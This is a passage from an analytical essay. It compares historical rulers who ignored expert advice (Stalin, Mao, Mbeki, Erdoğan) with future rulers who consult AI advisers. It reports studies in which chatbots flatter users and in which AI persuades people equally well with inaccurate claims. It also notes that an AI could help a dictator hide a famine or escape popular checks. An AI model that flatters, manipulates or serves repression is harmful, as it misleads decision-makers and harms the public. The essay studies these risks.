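Turkey's interest rate rise in June 2023 was far smaller than economists had expected, according to BBC News' *Turkey hikes interest rates as Erdogan stages economic U-turn*. A commentary published by Ammon News called it a detour to avoid a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs out of foreign currency to pay for imports and debts. Rates then stayed high for three years, which suggests that it was more than a detour. OSW, a Polish research institute, thinks Turkey's further stabilisation depends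 partly on how intense its domestic political conflicts become.

Mbeki's government reversed its policy largely without him. Nattrass records that he withdrew from the public debate in October 2000, while his health minister kept resisting antiretroviral drugs. According to i-Base's *Mbeki backs down*, officials later said he accepted that the epidemic and the government's response had damaged the country and its image abroad. The health ministry told Duesberg and Rasnick to stop signing letters as Mbeki's advisers.

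Commentators quoted in Health-e News' *AIDS the year in review* could not decide whether Mbeki had changed his mind about AIDS or wanted to keep rich countries' support for the New Partnership for Africa's Development, his economic plan for the continent. His later conduct suggests he had not changed his mind. According to the introduction to an extract from a memoir by Edwin Cameron, a Constitutional Court judge with HIV, Mbeki admitted after leaving office that he had helped write a booklet denying the accepted science of AIDS.

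In August 2003, with an election due the following year, the cabinet endorsed a report on treatment from health and treasury officials. Mail & Guardian's *Aids* (2003) names two ministers, Kader Asmal and Jeff Radebe, and the ruling party's head of elections among those who pushed for the change. These politicians had less to lose than Mbeki by backing down, because they had not personally questioned the science. Stalin's and Mao's colleagues could not act this way without risking their careers, and often their lives.

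The reversals also differed in speed and in what officials admitted. The Soviet nuclear industry acted within weeks of the Chernobyl explosion, whereas the 1937 census stayed secret for half a century. The Chinese Communist Party eventually admitted the errors of the Great Leap. The Soviet party dropped Lysenko but tacitly banned criticism of him until the mid-1980s. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, people who investigated the 1948 session faced prosecution or had to leave the country.

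## What the cases suggest about rulers with AI advisers

Some people expect AI advisers to succeed where Vavilov and Peng Dehuai failed, because they could know far more than any human and would have no career or family for a ruler to threaten. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay about whether people in the future will aim at what is morally best, discusses a strong version of this hope. A "surprising number" of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a nearly ideal future, because they expected the dictator to work out what is truly valuable, come to want it and mostly achieve it. According to MacAskill's summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, some people who think this also doubt that there are objective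 moral truths.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI will probably reason about ethics better than any human, but they see no reason to think its advice alone would make powerful people care about what is good.

### The case for optimism

Many moral disputes are really disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a well-informed adviser could settle their disagreement. Other disputes come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both points have some force.

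They give less weight to the argument that a ruler with almost unlimited wealth would satisfy his own wants and spend the rest on others. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. A ruler's selfish wants may also have no limit if, for example, he wants ever more monuments to himself.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI advice could improve rulers' decisions even if the rulers themselves are no better. He made the case in a 2024 interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*. He imagines AI systems whose honesty outsiders have tested and whose answers everyone can see. His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Local officials in Wuhan had reason to play down the outbreak, because bureaucrats try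 to avoid blame. If a trusted system had advised them to raise the alarm, they could have defended doing so by citing its advice. A politician who paid for vaccines before the trials had finished could have used the same defence if the vaccines had failed. A leader who went against advice "that everyone knows is the best estimate" would look much worse to voters if things then went wrong.

In terms of the persistence rule, public advice of this kind would make failure more damaging to the ruler and backing down less damaging, which private advice seldom does. This is the strongest reason to expect AI advisers to do better than the honest advisers of the past.

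South Africa is a partial test of public advice. More than 5,000 scientists publicly declared that HIV causes AIDS. Mbeki dismissed the declaration, but judges and cabinet colleagues could rely on the same science when they acted without him. This suggests public advice works mainly through people who can constrain the ruler. Stalin and Mao faced no voters or independent judges, so Shulman's mechanism would probably have done little in their cases beyond protecting lower officials who reported bad news.

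### What an AI adviser could know

Before the Chernobyl accident, warnings were scattered among institutes and ministries. An AI adviser that had read the studies of the 1975 accident near Leningrad and the measurements of 1983 could have connected them and told the operators why the control rods were dangerous. An AI adviser might also have helped Mao in the winter of 1959–60, when false harvest reports were reaching Beijing. Economists later estimated the harvests from weather, soil and land area, and a similar estimate at the time would have shown that the reported crops were impossible. Both examples are hypothetical and assume that someone would have given the AI the records.

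An AI adviser's better reasoning does not help a ruler much if all its information comes from frightened people. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus describes how Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone and in secret. Putin relied on informants, spies and senior officers who told their superiors what they wanted to hear. An AI advising Putin would have read the same reports. It might have noticed contradictions between them, but it could not have interviewed Ukrainians itself. Elkus also points out that people learn to trick automated systems. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, worked together to raise the prices set by the companies' software. Officials whose careers depended on an AI system's judgement of their province would have the same incentive to trick it.

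Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data, could make an autocrat's information worse. Suppose a government trains a system on arrest records to identify likely dissidents. If the police have mostly arrested members of one ethnic group, the system will flag more of that group. The police will then arrest more of them, and the new records will seem to confirm the system's predictions. The leader's ideology also shapes what officials ask such a system to do, so its results "reflect the leader's prejudices right back at him".

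Democracies have the same problem, but people whom the software treats unfairly can protest, sue or vote. In an autocracy the officials and the algorithms share prejudices, and nobody outside is free to correct them. The essay gives an example from Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he had presented as a triumph of smart technology. He later acknowledged that officials had moved people from rural homes into city apartments to improve the poverty statistics.

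ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the essay, and the similar systems that most people now consult learn from text written all over the world, not only from one government's files. A ruler who asked such a system about his economy could get an outside view that his own statistics office would not dare to give him. This weakens the feedback loop that Farrell and colleagues described, at least for general questions. But such a system does not help with facts that only local officials know, such as how much grain a county holds, and the ruler can still control which system he consults.

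### Who decides what the adviser may say

Stalin could have Kraval shot for an unwelcome census. A ruler can't frighten an AI adviser that way, but can frighten the people who train it. They decide which questions it will answer and how, so a ruler who wants agreeable advice can get it by putting pressure on their company.

Several governments already set rules for what AI systems may say. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. The leadership could in principle keep an uncensored system for itself, since the measures apply only to public services. But a country whose engineers mostly train censored systems may find it hard to build an honest one, and an official who proposed one would be taking a risk. This inference rests on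 the case of the Soviet statisticians, who kept distorting their figures long after the executions had stopped.

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told American agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order can be read as protecting the government from advice that carries a supplier's politics, which an honest ruler should want, or as letting the government decide what counts as bias. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology to keep out, and a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to guess what else officials would dislike. The order does not govern what companies sell to other customers. Which reading proves right depends on who judges neutrality and whether outsiders can check the judgement.

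Suppliers of AI advisers have their own interests. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a government deciding how to regulate OpenAI could hardly trust ChatGPT if it recommended rules that suited OpenAI. He expects top leaders in countries like China and the United States to have systems that their allies or subordinates built, or at least audited. Leaders would trust the advice of these systems, but the allies might build in their own opinions. Similarly, Moorhouse and MacAskill write that politicians choose human advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong.

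Egorov and Sonin explained that insecure dictators prefer mediocre ministers because they are less able to judge when a plot would succeed. If a ruler could be sure that an AI adviser would never join a plot, he could have both ability and loyalty. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a summary of an economic model, describes a cycle in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power later worse for him, so he values loyalty even more and makes more mistakes. An AI adviser could break this cycle, provided that the ruler did not judge its loyalty by whether it agreed with him.

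Shulman worries that some regimes would do just that. A ruling party might measure its members' loyalty and use AI to raise the score. Sincere believers would score highest, so after some years the party would choose its leaders from people its own system had taught to believe. Shulman contrasts this with Gorbachev, who reached the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible. Iran's ruling clerics might likewise notice that some AI systems weaken their users' faith, ban those systems and adopt ones that strengthen it, including for themselves. The nine cases make the danger look real, since most of the lasting reversals came from successors who did not share their predecessor's commitment.

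Shulman still expects AI to improve public knowledge greatly overall. He notes that openly dishonest propaganda has never been popular, and that the Soviet party called its newspaper *Pravda*, or "truth". But he thinks people would accept a system that reasoned normally about computer code and plumbing and made excuses only for their religion or politics.

### Flattery

A ruler can get some flattery from current AI systems without asking for it. Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used chatbots for a second opinion, including to ask whether he should think the opposite. That is a sensible question, but researchers have found that chatbots tend to lean towards the user's own view.

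*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

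The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a flattering version, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and others got one that did not flatter. The first group rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the second and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

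People may choose flattery even after trying the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging system, then picked one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, who often said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging system were more likely to say it had given the most objective advice.

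Even so, flattering advice can be better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But the conversations moved people away from their first leaning, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers the economists surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite.

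Their explanation is that the chatbot still mentioned considerations people had overlooked. When they instructed it to flatter people more, it shifted their choices less, but it still did not make those choices more extreme than having no chatbot. Participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) may help explain why people's preferences differ between experiments. In that study, people's trust in a system rose as it agreed with them more, then fell when the agreement became excessive.

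These results conflict less than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with franker advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattering advice with no advice. A ruler who consulted an ordinary chatbot might therefore learn something, but less than he would from a franker one.

To see what a ruler would lose with a flattering adviser, suppose he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that his policy is failing. An honest adviser judges correctly nine times in ten. A flattering adviser makes the same judgements but reports half of its bad news as good news.

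| | Honest adviser | Flattering adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Reports failure when the policy is failing | 90% | 45% |
| Reports failure when the policy is working | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of failure after a report of failure | 79% | 79% |
| Chance of failure after a report of success | 5% | 20% |

Bad news is as convincing from a flatterer as from an honest adviser, but the ruler hears it half as often from the flatterer. When the flatterer brings good news, the ruler should still assume a 20 per cent chance of failure. If he mistakes the flatterer for an honest adviser, he will put the chance at 5 per cent and stop worrying.

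None of these experiments involved rulers. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leanings minutes earlier, on questions that did not affect their reputations. Stalin had held Lamarckian views for about forty years when he read that the branched wheat had failed. A ruler would probably be harder to persuade than the participants and better able to get as much flattery as he wanted, but nobody has tested this.

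### Could an AI adviser make a ruler believe?

In five of the nine cases the ruler heard accurate information and did not believe it, so an adviser's persuasiveness could matter more than its knowledge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main ones, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated subject did. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

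In another experiment, the persuaders asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

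AI advisers may be more persuasive than human ones, which is a reason to doubt the comparison with past rulers. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2022 that algorithms were probably poor at changing people's minds about closely held values such as politics. The newer evidence suggests that they underestimated AI systems, which converted 48 per cent of the people who had opposed the policy at the start, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for human persuaders. The geneticists never had the chance to spend hours patiently answering Stalin's objections, which an AI adviser could do every day.

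But the effect mostly faded, from an initial shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. The participants were volunteers, and most were discussing policies they weren't responsible for. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the subject. Danish councillors, who were working politicians, resisted even simple figures that contradicted their views on public services.

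A ruler also chooses whom to talk to. Lysenko was persuasive too, and he kept his access to Stalin while the geneticists lost theirs. If inaccurate claims persuade as well as accurate ones, AI would be a powerful tool for a modern Lysenko. Shulman notes that false doctrines have usually struggled to find expert defenders, and gives the example that hardly any scientists will defend the belief that the Earth is only a few thousand years old. AI could produce any number of polished arguments for such a belief. Lysenko's supporters needed arrests and dismissals to dominate Soviet biology, but a future ruler might impose a false doctrine more quietly by using AI to produce more arguments than its critics can.

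Hackenburg and colleagues write that companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. If only a few companies supply the best systems, those companies may influence a ruler more than any minister does.

### From belief to action

Mao believed much of what he heard about hunger in 1959 and about household contracts in 1962, but he acted on neither, so convincing him of more facts would have achieved little. An adviser could still have helped him change course without humiliation, and giving rulers this kind of help is perhaps the most promising use of AI in such cases.

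China's leaders managed this after Mao's death by relabelling household farming as socialist, and Erdoğan did it by leaving the rise in interest rates to his finance minister. Both arrangements took political skill, and China's took years. An AI adviser could suggest dozens of them in an afternoon and estimate how each would look to the ruler's supporters. Shulman's point about blame also applies, because a ruler could say that new analysis had revealed something nobody could have known before. We can only guess whether rulers would accept such help. It would have suited Khrushchev better than Mao, because Khrushchev could have blamed Lysenko for misleading him, while Mao valued collective farming for its own sake.

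An adviser could also appeal to the ruler's interests. Shulman imagines a system that tells a president how slow vaccine trials will hurt his chances of re-election, or tells China's leaders how an epidemic could damage the party. Erdoğan's change of course within hours in November 2020 shows that such news can change a ruler's mind. But this helps the public only where its interests match the ruler's. The same system could tell a dictator how to hide a famine, or how many people he could imprison without endangering his rule.

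### Where the comparison with past rulers is weak

The nine cases are mostly about facts and means. Stalin wanted more grain, and the geneticists told him how to get it. The dictator in Moorhouse and MacAskill's discussion has to change what he wants, which is harder. They distinguish between wanting to do whatever turns out to be best and wanting a particular thing that one believes is best. Someone of the second kind who wants to help the poor would carry on in the same way even if he learned that something else mattered more. They think most people are like this.

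A man may suspect that years of moral reflection would convince him that his partner has no special claim on his money, but he will probably still buy his partner a birthday present. Even a patient adviser might fail to convince him, much as a modern visitor would struggle to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest. If moral beliefs move people to act, those who like their lives as they are have a reason not to learn what morality requires. If they don't, a ruler could learn the truth and ignore it.

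The cases support this argument only indirectly. A ruler who rejects facts that would serve his own aims seems even less likely to accept advice to change those aims. That inference could fail, because some rulers may have resisted facts to avoid admitting fault, and a question about the distant future might not threaten anyone's pride. The case closest to moral advice is the dispute over household farming, in which Mao turned a question about harvests into a choice between socialism and capitalism and then refused to discuss yields.

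The selection of cases also exaggerates how often rulers refuse advice. Many Brazilian mayors adopted a cheap policy after a 45-minute talk, and officials would probably be similarly receptive to AI advice on tax collection or hospital staffing. Most government work is like this, so AI advisers could do a great deal of good without changing a dictator's mind on the subject he cares about most.

The cases may also make the future look too safe. The reversals came from a ruler's death or fall, from markets, courts and colleagues, or from a disaster too large to ignore. These pressures worked because the ruler needed other people. Khrushchev could not easily arrest the physicists who opposed Lysenko, and Erdoğan needed foreign lenders. If AI systems did the work of physicists, tax collectors and soldiers, a ruler could dismiss all of these people and lose less by it. Shulman argues that soldiers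 who might refuse to join a coup protect a democracy, and that replacing them with obedient machines would remove that protection.

Public pressure on rulers may also weaken. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* warns that AI-generated videos are filling public debate with trivia and dulling civil society, though its argument is more cultural than empirical. In South Africa, civil society included the campaigners who took the government to court.

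Shulman proposes building the missing checks into AI systems. He suggests that systems working for police and armies should refuse to take part in a coup, that several political parties should approve the rules the systems follow, and that rival parties should be able to inspect the systems. Such a system would resemble South Africa's Constitutional Court more than an adviser, because it could refuse an order without having to persuade anyone. A democracy could adopt these rules before it came to depend on AI, but a dictator who already controlled the systems would have little reason to.
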